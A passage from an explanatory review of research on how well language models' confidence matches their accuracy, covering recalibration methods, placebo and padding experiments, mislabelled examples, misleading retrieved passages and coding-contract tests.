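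Li and colleagues got better results by combining the model's predictions from several runs with different examples or wording. Combining them by maximum probability improved calibration and kept accuracy comparable or better. This suggests that some of the error in logit confidence comes from the particular examples and wording in the prompt. The improvement doesn't require the model to assess itself more accurately on a single run.

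### Rescaling confidence

A researcher who has labelled data can try to correct a model's confidence after the fact. The standard method is temperature scaling. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives each option a score $z_j$, and temperature scaling divides all the scores by a constant $T$:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/T)}{\sum_i \exp(z_i/T)}.$$

A $T$ above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a $T$ below 1 makes them more extreme. The options keep the same ranking, so the model's answer doesn't change. The researcher chooses the $T$ that best fits the labelled data.

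Hanlin Zhang and colleagues tried three versions of temperature scaling: one temperature for each number of examples, one fitted with zero examples and used for every other number, and one for each fixed prompt. None gave satisfactory calibration. The second was unlikely to work because confidence changes so much with the first example, but it is more surprising that the third failed. In the paper's 2024 published version, they reported that another method, scaling-binning, consistently reduced the calibration error. It first fits a smooth correction, as temperature scaling does, then sorts the corrected values into bins and replaces each value with the average for its bin.

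Temperature scaling moves all of a model's confidence values towards an even split or all of them away from it. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives half its answers a confidence of 0.60 and the other half 0.95, and is right 80% of the time in both groups. Correcting the first group requires a temperature of 0.29 and correcting the second requires 2.12, so no single temperature can correct both. A method that adjusts different confidence ranges separately could assign 0.80 to each group. Such a mixture of underconfidence and overconfidence would explain why temperature scaling failed, though the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

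### Another meaning of calibration

Several methods for improving few-shot prompting have "calibration" in their names but aim mainly to raise accuracy. They try to remove label bias, a model's tendency to assign one label a higher probability regardless of the input. Contextual Calibration (2021) estimates this bias by replacing the input with a placeholder such as "N/A" and recording the probability the model assigns to each label. Batch Calibration estimates it by averaging the model's predictions over many test inputs.

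Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, use the worked examples themselves. Their method, In-Context Calibration, has the model predict the label of each example with the other examples in the prompt. If $\bar{P}$ is the average of those predictions, the corrected scores are

$$\tilde{z} = z - \log \bar{P}.$$

Suppose a model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2. For a new review, it gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3. Subtracting the logarithms is the same as dividing each probability by its average and rescaling the results to sum to 1. This yields 0.37 for "positive" and 0.63 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". If the original preference for "positive" was only a bias, the new answer is more likely to be right, but the calculation doesn't ensure that answers with a confidence of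 0.63 are right 63% of the time.

Jang and colleagues judged their method by F1, a measure of classification quality, and found it about 6% better than rival methods on the original tasks. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a method that adjusts labels according to how unlikely the model found each example's true label. Average accuracy with this method was 72.09% with 10 examples and 72.20% with 15, so most of the gain came within the first 10. Neither F1 nor accuracy measures whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy.

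Removing label bias can change many answers without improving calibration, unlike temperature scaling, which can correct confidence while leaving every answer the same. Villuri and colleagues corrected label bias in their logic experiment by subtracting a constant from the scores. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) applied In-Context Calibration to Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Average accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.2%, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 25.7% to 27.8%. They suggest that subtracting the estimated bias can do harm when the examples are not representative.

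### Newer models

Dhar and colleagues also studied how calibration changes with the number of examples. They tested three open models (Phi-4-mini, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B) on eight classification tasks, and the commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash on four. As examples were added, accuracy usually rose, but the ECE of the uncorrected confidence fell only slightly. Averaged over the open models, it was 19.0% with 3 to 10 examples in the prompt and 18.1% with 5 to 15.

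The average hides some erratic results on individual datasets. On When2Call, which tests whether a model knows when to use an external tool, ECE got worse while accuracy stayed stable. The most likely cause is a change in confidence, which would make this a dissociation in the strict sense. When the model had to check Wikipedia comments for toxicity, ECE went up and down as the prompt got longer.

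Unlike LLaMA on SST-2, these models seem to have been mostly overconfident. The clearest case is Phi-4-mini on WildGuard, a set of prompts to sort into 15 categories of harm. With randomly chosen examples, its accuracy was 26.4% and its ECE 46.5%. Confidence can't fall below zero, so underconfidence can account for at most 26.4 percentage points of the error, and overconfidence must account for at least the other 20.1.

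Choosing better examples had a larger effect than adding more. When Dhar and colleagues picked the examples most similar to each new input instead of random ones, Phi-4-mini's average accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8%, and its ECE fell from 25.7% to 18.3%. If nearly all the calibration error was overconfidence, mean confidence rose from about 85% to 88%. The ECE would then have fallen because accuracy rose more than confidence did.

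### Using the examples as a test

Dhar and colleagues mainly aimed to correct a language model's confidence using only the examples already in the prompt. Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a separate network with 0.61 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the models it corrects. It uses the predictions that a language model makes at every position in the prompt, including the positions where the examples' labels appear.

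It works as follows:

1. The language model reads the examples in order. Before it reaches each label, the researchers record the probabilities it gives to the possible labels, based only on the examples so far.
2. They compare each prediction with the true label, which comes next in the prompt.
3. For each position, they give CalibFormer five numbers. Two are the probabilities of the model's first and second choices. The other three concern the previous example: whether the model got it right, what probability $g$ it gave to the true label, and the squared shortfall $(1-g)^2$.
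4. CalibFormer reads this sequence and estimates the probability that the model's answer to the new input is right.
5. The researchers find the temperature at which the model's top label has exactly this probability, and use it to adjust the probabilities of all the labels. The model's answer stays the same.

Suppose the model gave 0.7 to "toxic" and 0.3 to "not toxic" for the third example, and the true label was "not toxic". For the fourth example, it gives 0.8 to its first choice and 0.2 to its second. CalibFormer's input at the fourth position is then (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.49). The 0 records the mistake on the third example, and the last two numbers show how large the error was. The input contains no information about what the text meant or which task it came from, so the same calibrator can work for any classification task.

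Dhar and colleagues trained CalibFormer on the predictions of three other language models on ten other datasets, with 5,000 sequences for each combination. If $\hat{c}_t$ is its estimate at position $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 when the language model was right and 0 when it was wrong, the loss for a prompt with $k$ examples is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=6}^{k+1}\big[a_t \log \hat{c}_t + (1-a_t)\log(1-\hat{c}_t)\big].$$

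The sum starts at the sixth position so that CalibFormer must learn from the pattern of earlier successes and failures instead of memorising how hard each training task is. The researchers also altered some sequences, for example by replacing true labels with random ones that agreed or disagreed with the model's predictions, so that the training data would cover both well-calibrated and badly calibrated models.

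The table gives average ECE on the new tasks with randomly chosen examples. The middle column shows the better of two simpler methods, which fit a single temperature to the model's predictions on the examples in each prompt.

| Model | Uncorrected | One temperature per prompt | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 20.9% | 7.5% | 5.5% |
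| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

Temperature scaling worked well here, although it had failed for Hanlin Zhang and colleagues, possibly because flattening the probabilities is the right correction for models that are overconfident almost everywhere. CalibFormer improved on temperature scaling in most cases, but could slightly worsen calibration where a model was already well calibrated. With similar examples, it raised Qwen3.5-9B's ECE on medical questions from 4.4% to 5.6%.

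### Evidence in the prompt and knowledge in the model

CalibFormer's success shows that the prompt and the model's predictions together contain usable evidence about the model's accuracy. It does not show that the models knew when they were likely to be wrong and failed to say so. CalibFormer is given the true labels of the examples and a record of how the model's predictions compared with them, and it learned to interpret such records from many thousands of answers marked right or wrong.

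This complicates the contrast between worked examples and episodes with feedback, because researchers can measure how often the model succeeds by checking what it would have answered at each step. The model might be able to do the same, since it predicts each label before reading the true one. Gemini's interface does not return probabilities for text already in the prompt, so researchers have to query the model again for every example to get these answers.

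The results with longer prompts suggest that the models make little use of this evidence. Every recalibration method improved with more examples, so the evidence was getting stronger, but the uncorrected ECE barely changed. A Bayesian whose confident predictions were repeatedly contradicted by the labels would normally become less confident about the next example. The nearly unchanged ECE therefore counts against the view that confidence follows what the model has learned, unless the models treat earlier surprises as weak evidence about the next input. It doesn't support the reporting view much either, because nobody has shown that the models compute their own success rate.

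Much of the correction may come from little more than that success rate. When Dhar and colleagues gave CalibFormer only the model's confidence and its record of right and wrong predictions, average ECE was 5.47%, compared with 5.41% with all five numbers and 18.12% without correction. Logistic regression, a much simpler method, reached 5.74% using averages over the examples. Giving CalibFormer embeddings of the text, which represent what the inputs were about, made it worse on new tasks, with an ECE of 8.46%.

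Giving every answer the same confidence can also produce a low ECE, so the Brier score is a stricter test. It averages the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, and it also improves when the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. For Phi-4-mini with random examples, CalibFormer reduced ECE by 72% but the Brier score by only 13%, from 0.646 to 0.560. Fitting one temperature per prompt had already lowered the Brier score to about 0.574.

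## Does confidence respond to information or only to more context?

Worked examples make a prompt longer, more regular and more informative, and any of these changes could raise confidence. Hanlin Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by repeating one example, but their confidence figures were too odd to be conclusive. A cleaner method is to add text that contains no information about the answer. If confidence still rises, the increase can't be due to the model learning something relevant. False information allows a different test, because a model can learn exactly what is in its prompt and still be wrong.

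### Guessing games with clues

In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Caiqi Zhang, Ruihan Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models clues to an answer one at a time over a conversation. In their city game, the clues might be that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the answer is Bogor, Indonesia. A second game uses yes-or-no questions about an object. They also used two sets of quiz questions with increasingly specific clues.

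The researchers created the games by having one model, which knew the secret answer, give clues while another guessed and judged whether other answers were still possible. They kept only conversations that ended with a correct guess and no other possible answers, which left 223 cities and 226 objects. The tested models (Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion) read these fixed conversations and gave an answer and a confidence after each clue.

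The researchers compared five measures of confidence. Two were stated ratings, one given at once and one after some reasoning. The others were self-consistency, P(True) and a new measure, P(Sufficient). For P(Sufficient), they asked the model whether the clues so far were enough to conclude that its answer was right, and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". If the answer is Bogor and the model guesses it after learning only that the city is in Asia, P(Sufficient) should still be close to zero, because hundreds of other cities fit.

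They used Kendall's tau to measure whether confidence rises over a conversation. For a conversation of $L$ turns,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{L(L-1)/2},$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs of turns in which the later turn has higher confidence, and $D$ is the number in which it has lower confidence. Ratings of 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9 form six pairs. Five rise and one falls, so $\tau$ is 4/6, or 0.67. A rating that never changes has a $\tau$ of 0.

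Their calibration error is a variant of ECE that groups answers by how far through the conversation they come instead of by confidence. The table gives the range across the four models in the city game, where average accuracy was only 13–19%.

| Measure | Kendall's tau | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated rating | −0.07 to 0.53 | 0.49–0.75 |
| Stated rating after reasoning | 0.18–0.79 | 0.65–0.72 |
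| Self-consistency | 0.03–0.36 | 0.38–0.69 |
| P(True) | 0.03–0.55 | 0.38–0.80 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.51–0.84 | 0.05–0.35 |

Most of these measures were very overconfident, and some barely rose as clues accumulated. P(Sufficient) did best on both scores, but its low calibration error is less impressive because accuracy was low. Any measure that usually gives low values would be close to accuracy in that case. On the quiz questions, which had only one possible answer from the start, P(Sufficient) had a smaller advantage, and self-consistency was often better calibrated.

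Even a perfect reasoner's confidence doesn't rise after every clue. Suppose it gives Jakarta, on the coast, a probability of 0.6, and three inland cities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If it learns that the city is inland, its best guess now has a probability of 0.5, so confidence has correctly fallen. If it learns that the city is coastal, confidence rises to 1. The average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is higher than the original 0.6. In general, for a Bayesian,

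$$E\Big[\max_y\, p(y \mid \text{clue})\Big] \ge \max_y\, p(y),$$

so a clue can lower confidence in one game, but should not lower the average over many games if the reasoner's assumptions are true.

### A turn with no clue in it

Confidence might rise with the number of turns, whatever they contain. To check this, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues replaced the latest clue with a placebo, a question and answer that add words but no useful information. In the city game, one placebo asked whether the city contains buildings. In the object game, one asked "Is it what it is?" (A few of the object placebos do carry a little information. Learning that the object is "part of reality" rules out unicorns.)

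The table shows the percentage-point change in average confidence in the city game after a placebo and after the real clue. The stated ratings are those given without reasoning.

| Model | P(True): placebo | P(True): clue | P(Sufficient): placebo | P(Sufficient): clue | Stated: placebo | Stated: clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | +11.75 | +9.69 | +1.70 | +9.84 | +1.67 | −0.18 |
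| Llama 3.1-70B | −0.02 | +7.01 | −11.30 | +13.31 | +2.40 | +12.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −3.78 | +10.32 | −21.34 | +4.39 | −1.06 | −9.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +14.61 | +29.27 | −11.80 | −12.98 | −3.28 | +6.36 |

For Llama 3.1-8B, an uninformative placebo clue, such as that the city has buildings, raised P(True) more than a real clue did. For Qwen2.5-72B, a placebo had half the effect of a real clue. For these two models, P(True) evidently responded to the extra turn itself.

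But this was not the usual result. In 40 comparisons across five measures, two games and four models, real clues had a statistically significant effect 27 times and placebos 18 times. Chance alone would produce about two significant effects, but many of the placebo effects were decreases in confidence. If we average the published changes for the four measures other than P(Sufficient), a real clue raised confidence by 5.0 points and a placebo lowered it by 0.3. So confidence did respond to information on average, and longer conversations alone did not generally raise it.

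P(Sufficient) often fell after a placebo. Caiqi Zhang and colleagues count this in its favour, interpreting it as a penalty for useless turns, but that seems too generous. Telling the model that the city has buildings doesn't change whether the earlier clues establish the answer, so a sound judgement of sufficiency would not change either. The 21-point fall for Qwen2.5-7B is as much an effect of irrelevant text as a 21-point rise would be. For Qwen2.5-72B, P(Sufficient) also fell about as much after a real clue as after a placebo.

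Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell by 9.29 points after a real clue, which probably brought it closer to the model's accuracy, since its confidence started at 69% and its accuracy in this game averaged 13%. Without that gap, the fall would look like the clearest failure, because average confidence should not fall when a model gets useful information. The paper doesn't report how accuracy changed in the placebo test, so we can't tell whether any improvement in calibration happened because the model detected that its answers were unreliable or for some unrelated reason.

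The researchers did compare accuracy when they changed only the layout of the clues, condensing each conversation into a short summary and giving it to the model in a single turn. Accuracy stayed about the same, but confidence often changed substantially. In the object game, Qwen2.5-7B's P(Sufficient) fell from 63% to 13%. In the city game, Llama 3.1-8B's P(True) fell from 81% to 52%, while Llama 3.1-70B's stated confidence rose from 81% to 88%. These are dissociations in the strict sense. They are stronger evidence than the placebo results against the view that confidence follows what the model has learned, because the model had nearly the same information in both conditions and used it about equally well.

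### Padding a mathematics problem with Shakespeare

A reasoning model's confidence in its own work also depends on what else is in the prompt. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays in front of olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of five recent models fell by between 2.5 points (Gemini 3 Flash Preview) and 9.8 points (gpt-oss-120b). The models still understood the task. On other mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B dismissed the plays as irrelevant whenever it mentioned them in its reasoning. But models wrote much less reasoning, mostly because they checked less after finding a first answer.

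To test confidence, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written for MATH-500 problems and cut off the last 64 tokens. They placed the same unfinished reasoning after different prompts and had the model choose one of ten confidence categories, from "no chance" to "almost certain". The table gives the share of problems for which the model chose the highest category.

| Where the reasoning came from | Problem alone | 128 tokens added | 16,000 tokens added | Unrelated earlier turns |
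|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| Problem after irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |

Each row uses the same reasoning, so the differences within it come entirely from the surrounding text. Differences within a column show that the content of the reasoning matters too. Reasoning the model had written after irrelevant text generally contained less checking, and with nothing added to the prompt, the model was less often almost certain about it than about the other reasoning. Adding 16,000 tokens shrank that difference from 21 points to 5. Padding therefore raised confidence and made it less sensitive to the reasoning the model was supposed to be judging, although part of the shrinkage is inevitable when both figures approach 100%.

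The effect is consistent but smaller than it looks from these percentages. The model nearly always chose one of the top two categories (probabilities of 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0). When asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, it usually answered 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose only from 85.9% to 90.4%. The researchers also didn't measure whether the higher ratings were less accurate.

In a related experiment, researchers took olympiad reasoning written with Shakespeare's plays earlier in the prompt and added an instruction to check everything again. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy was 68.3% with the plays still in the prompt and 71.8% with them removed, and Qwen3.5-27B's was 68.5% and 69.3%. If Qwen3-32B behaves similarly, irrelevant text makes a model more confident in a piece of reasoning and slightly less able to reach the right answer from it.

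The padding contained no mathematics, so the change is hard to explain if confidence follows what a model has learned, and easier to explain if it follows how settled the answer is. When the model continued its nearly finished reasoning, it ended within 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of padding. With the padding, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The padding seems to have made the model more likely to commit to its answer, which fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts commitment better than it predicts correctness.

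Irrelevant text can also raise stated confidence when models answer from retrieved documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave four open models one passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two others, and asked for a confidence rating. Irrelevant passages raised stated confidence in the two models whose average ratings they plot.

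Added context does not always raise confidence. *URAG* (2026), a benchmark of uncertainty in retrieval-augmented systems, added ten random documents to the ten that the system had retrieved. On two of three tasks, most systems became less accurate and, appropriately, less certain. On the third, which the underlying model could already do well, the added documents made no difference.

### Random and flipped labels

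Wrong labels on worked examples are harder to dismiss than Shakespeare, because the format of the prompt implies that the labels are right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy fell only slightly. For one version of GPT-J, it fell by 5.0 percentage points, or by 3.5 when the random labels were drawn in the same proportions as in the real data. They concluded that examples mainly show a model the format, the possible labels and the kind of input to expect.

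Accuracy turned out to be an insensitive measure. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, repeated the experiment with LLaMA and Falcon models and also recorded the probability the models gave each label. On SST-2, the film-review task, random labels clearly lowered the accuracy of only one of the Falcon models. But the entropy, or spread, of the Falcon models' predictions rose as random labels accumulated. For LLaMA-2-70B, the average log probability of the right label was 0.51 lower with random labels than with correct ones. In natural logarithms, that means the model typically gave the right label about 60% as much probability with random labels as with correct ones.

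Confidence fell while accuracy hardly moved, but this dissociation is sensible. Random labels are evidence that the labels in this task are unpredictable, so a Bayesian would become less certain after seeing them. The models were underconfident only because the researchers scored the final answer against the true label. If they had drawn that label at random too, the lower confidence would have been correct. Almost the reverse happened in the coin-flip calculation, where confidence rose because the model assumed a rule that did not exist.

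Flipping every label, so that positive reviews are marked negative and the reverse, gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts its training. Kossen and colleagues found that small models learned flipped labels to some extent, and that even large models remained less certain about them than about normal labels. Entropy levelled off instead of continuing to fall, even when the researchers filled the prompt with as many examples as it could hold. They therefore dispute two claims they attribute to Wei and colleagues (2023), that large models can override what they learned in training and that small models do not change their predictions.

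A Bayesian who gave the flipped rule some initial probability would eventually become confident in it. The models may not have done so because they discount older examples, as Gupta and colleagues found with coin flips. If the total weight of the examples stops growing, they can never outweigh a strong expectation from training. Kossen and colleagues also found a preference for recent examples when they changed the labelling rule halfway through a prompt. Predictions leaned towards the later rule, even after the model had seen equal numbers of examples of both.

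*Overthinking the Truth* (2023) gives some support to the view that models hold information their output leaves out. On most datasets, GPT-J's accuracy with wrong labels fell further below its accuracy with correct labels as the number of examples grew. The researchers attribute this to the model copying the wrong labels, not to confusion. But predictions read from an earlier layer were more accurate than the final ones, so something closer to the right answer was present partway through the network, and later layers replaced it with what the examples taught.

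Newer models also become less certain, as measured by their token probabilities, when some examples are mislabelled or contradict others. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that for Mistral-7B, the rank correlation between the share of flipped labels and the entropy of the model's predictions ranged from 0.17 to 0.66 across five tests. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on inferring a rule from examples, some of which contradicted the others. The contradictions raised the average entropy of its next-token predictions from 0.095 to 0.116 nats as it reasoned. Switching off a few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, brought the entropy back towards its original level.

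### False passages

Stated confidence seems to reflect conflicting evidence less well. Liu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write passages supporting a wrong answer, then mixed two of them with the true passage. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1-8B, averaged over four sets of questions. The ranges show how the results vary with the true passage's position.

| Passages in the prompt | ECE | AUROC |
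|---|---|---|
| True passage alone | 0.093 | 0.684 |
| True passage and two irrelevant ones | 0.162–0.164 | 0.533–0.564 |
| True passage and two false ones | 0.445–0.525 | 0.431–0.599 |
| Irrelevant passages only | 0.273 | 0.738 |
| False passages only | 0.777 | 0.416 |

Liu and colleagues plot average confidence for two sets of questions. In both, it was about the same with false passages added as with the true passage alone, so the large rise in ECE probably occurred because accuracy collapsed while confidence barely changed. With only false passages, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means the model tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, presumably because it was most confident when it followed the passages.

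The result for irrelevant passages alone is more encouraging. The model had to rely on memory, and its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better than they did with the true passage. This would not happen if its confidence depended only on the amount of text in its prompt.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested how misleading passages written by GPT-4.1 mini affect a model's uncertainty on questions it could answer without help. They sampled 15 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 1 9B, and called a model mostly correct on a question if more than 60% of its answers were right and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. On questions where a misleading passage turned a model from mostly correct to mostly wrong, all three models' uncertainty tended to be lower or more tightly clustered than before. They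 also tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, but its uncertainty stayed relatively stable.

They present these changes as plotted distributions, so their size is hard to judge, and two features of the method may exaggerate them. The first is the choice of questions. A passage that left the model wavering between two answers would often leave it neither mostly correct nor mostly wrong, and such cases do not count. The second is the measure of uncertainty, which uses the raw scores $a_k$ of the $K$ likeliest tokens:

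$$\text{uncertainty} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}.$$

If two tokens score 20 and 18, this measure is 2/40 = 0.05. If they score 30 and 28, it falls to 2/60, or about 0.03. The tokens' relative probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12 in both cases, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. Reading a relevant passage could therefore lower the measure by raising all the leading scores, without making the model favour its answer any more strongly.

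### Is it a mistake to trust a false source?

The title of an earlier version of this work, *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, implies that the models should have flagged the misleading passages. Whether they should have depends on how reliable the passages could reasonably be expected to be.

Suppose a model's memory gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and A is right. A passage supports B, and the model assumes that passages are right 95% of the time. The odds on B are then

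$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.05} \approx 8.1,$$

so it should switch to B with a confidence of 0.89. It has gone from a hesitant right answer to a confident wrong one without any error in reasoning. Its assumption about passages might even be true in ordinary use, and fail only because the researchers made every passage false. High confidence here shows misplaced trust in a source, which is different from misjudging one's own abilities.

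By the same calculation, if the model gave A a probability of 0.99 from memory, the passage should reduce its confidence in A only to 0.84, and switching answers would be unreasonable. Zhou and colleagues used questions that the models had consistently answered correctly without help, so the models probably abandoned some fairly firm memories. But the models were instructed to answer only from the sources provided. A model that follows this instruction is reporting what the sources contain rather than estimating what is true, and it can be rightly confident in that report. To find out whether the model believed the passage, the researchers would have had to ask it separately whether the source was reliable. P(Sufficient) would not show this, because a false passage can be sufficient for a false conclusion.

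Conflicting passages make a better test, but not always. StrategyQA, one of Liu and colleagues' four datasets, consists of yes-or-no questions, so two false passages must support the same wrong answer. A reader who trusts all three passages equally will side with the majority and be confidently wrong. Llama 3.1-8B did worst on this dataset, with an ECE of up to 0.648 and an AUROC as low as 0.290.

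Trusting the passages can't justify high confidence when each gives a different answer. One question was about a character's home planet in *The Simpsons*. The true passage gave Rigel VII, and the false ones gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Someone who trusted the three passages equally and remembered nothing about the programme should give each answer a probability of about a third. Llama 3.1-8B noted that the passages conflicted, chose Omicron Persei 8 because it considered that passage's statement the most direct, and gave a confidence of 80%.

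Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 examples of its own reasoning, chosen because they correctly identified unhelpful or conflicting passages and gave well-calibrated ratings. On the same question, the model's confidence dropped to 10%, and its average ECE across the four datasets fell from 0.411 to 0.266. The original model had written about the conflict a few lines before giving its rating but didn't lower the rating to match.

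## Does a model revise its confidence after its own successes and failures?

A record of a model's own results is more direct evidence about its accuracy than worked examples or retrieved passages. If confidence depends on what the model has learned, it should move towards the success rate in the record. If it depends on how settled the answer is, the record should change it only by making the model's answers more or less uniform. On the reporting view, the model's internal estimate could improve while its stated rating stays the same. This is hard to rule out because these experiments measure only stated confidence.

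A short record should not completely change a sensible estimate. Suppose a model starts by expecting a success rate of $p_0$, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it came from $m$ earlier attempts. After $s$ successes in $n$ new attempts, a Bayesian's estimate is

$$\frac{m\,p_0 + s}{m + n}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.8$ and $m = 10$, four successes in eight attempts lower the estimate to 0.67. With $m = 100$, they lower it only to 0.78. A model's estimate can therefore account for its observed success rate and still stay above it, but the estimate should at least fall.

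### Coding contracts

Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models, the newest of which were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. They first asked each model to estimate its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

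The researchers then offered each model a series of nine coding contracts:

1. The model reads a task, states its chance of solving it and accepts or declines the contract.
2. If it accepts, it writes the code and learns whether the code passed every test. Success earns $1 and failure costs $1.
3. It learns its total profit and reads the next offer, with everything so far still in its context.

To fix the success rate, the researchers used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out after the set was built. Each model went through all $2^9 = 512$ possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable contracts. Across these sequences, half of the tasks at each position were solvable, whatever had come before. Competence could not change, so any change in average confidence had to come from the model's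 record of successes and failures or from the growing context.

The instructions encouraged learning by warning the model that some contracts were very hard and telling it to treat any contract it had accepted and failed as a sign of overconfidence.

Even so, every model's average estimate was above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's estimate hardly changed, while Claude Sonnet 3.5's fell somewhat and several other large models also became less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues stress that the models remained overconfident despite failing half the time in their own experience, but strictly, only a model that accepts every contract experiences that failure rate. A model that declines a contract never learns whether it would have succeeded, and if it tends to decline the unsolvable ones, it will succeed on more than half of those it accepts. An estimate that stays a little above 50% is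 therefore weaker evidence of a failure to learn than GPT-4.1's nearly constant estimate.

### More profit from the same judgement

GPT-4.5 and the Claude Sonnet models earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first, although they had become only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Let $h$ be the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $f$ the share of unsolvable ones. Because half the tasks are solvable,

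$$\text{expected profit per contract} = \tfrac{1}{2}(h - f).$$

A model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, and so does one that declines everything. A perfect judge earns 50 cents.

In an invented example, a model estimates a 90% chance of success on 60% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and a 70% chance on the rest. It accepts any contract with an estimate of at least 65%, so it accepts everything and makes no profit. If a few failures lead it to lower every estimate by 6 points, it rejects the tasks it now puts at 64% and earns (0.6 − 0.3)/2, or 15 cents per contract offered. Its average confidence falls only from 79% to 73%, but its acceptance rate falls from 100% to 45%. Its AUROC stays at 0.65.

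By the fifth contract, Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the offers. Its profits rose, but its AUROC did not improve. In several smaller models, AUROC got worse with experience. More capable models tended to gain more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

The successful models seem to have learned from the record to be more cautious in general, but little about which tasks they would fail. Yax and colleagues suggested that a model needs a record of similar questions to learn where its firm answers tend to be wrong. Eight varied Python tasks may be too few for that, though they are enough to show that a model's estimates are too high overall.

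### Acting on stated confidence

The contracts also provide a check on whether a model's decisions follow the probabilities it states. Barkan and colleagues grouped decisions by the model's profit $w$ at the time and found the threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fitted the thresholds.

From these thresholds they worked out how much each model valued money. At the threshold, accepting and declining should be equally attractive. If $u(w)$ is the value of having profit $w$, then

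$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1) + \big(1 - p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1) = u(w).$$

Someone who cared only about average profit would have a threshold of 50%. A threshold of 80% means that losing the next dollar hurts four times as much as winning one helps. All the models were risk-averse in this sense, so a modest fall in confidence could lead them to turn down many more contracts.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational, given the stated probabilities, and that the probabilities themselves were the problem. One of their two tests can't fail, however. They checked that $u$ always rises with profit, but the equation can be rearranged as

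$$\frac{u(w+1) - u(w)}{u(w) - u(w-1)} = \frac{1 - p_T(w)}{p_T(w)},$$

and the right-hand side is positive for any threshold between 0 and 1. Once $u$ rises at one step, it must rise at all of them. The other test, whether decisions follow a threshold at all, can fail, but a model that accepts almost everything passes it easily because a very low threshold fits its decisions. The evidence is best for models such as Sonnet 3.5 that accepted some contracts and declined many others.

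The models also stated each probability just before the decision, on the same line, so they may have based the decision on the number they had just written. The stated number would then still affect the decision, which fits Kumaran's finding that ratings predict whether a model will keep its answer.

Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment, so the models had no chance to count their failures or compare a new task with old ones before replying. The models might use the same record better with reasoning switched on.

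### Telling a model that it is overconfident

Instead of leaving a model to interpret its own record, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, include the interpretation in the prompt. They developed the method from an earlier version called the Credence Calibration Game. A model first answers 50 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, the set built around common misconceptions, and states its confidence $c$ in each answer. It scores

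$$30\log_2(4c) \ \text{if right}, \qquad 30\log_2\!\Big(\frac{4(1-c)}{3}\Big) \ \text{if wrong}.$$

A model that states 90% confidence gains 55 points for a right answer and loses 87 for a wrong one. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. A model that is right 70% of the time does best on average by stating 70%, which earns it about 19 points a question. It would average about 13 points by stating 90% and would lose about 14 by stating 99%.

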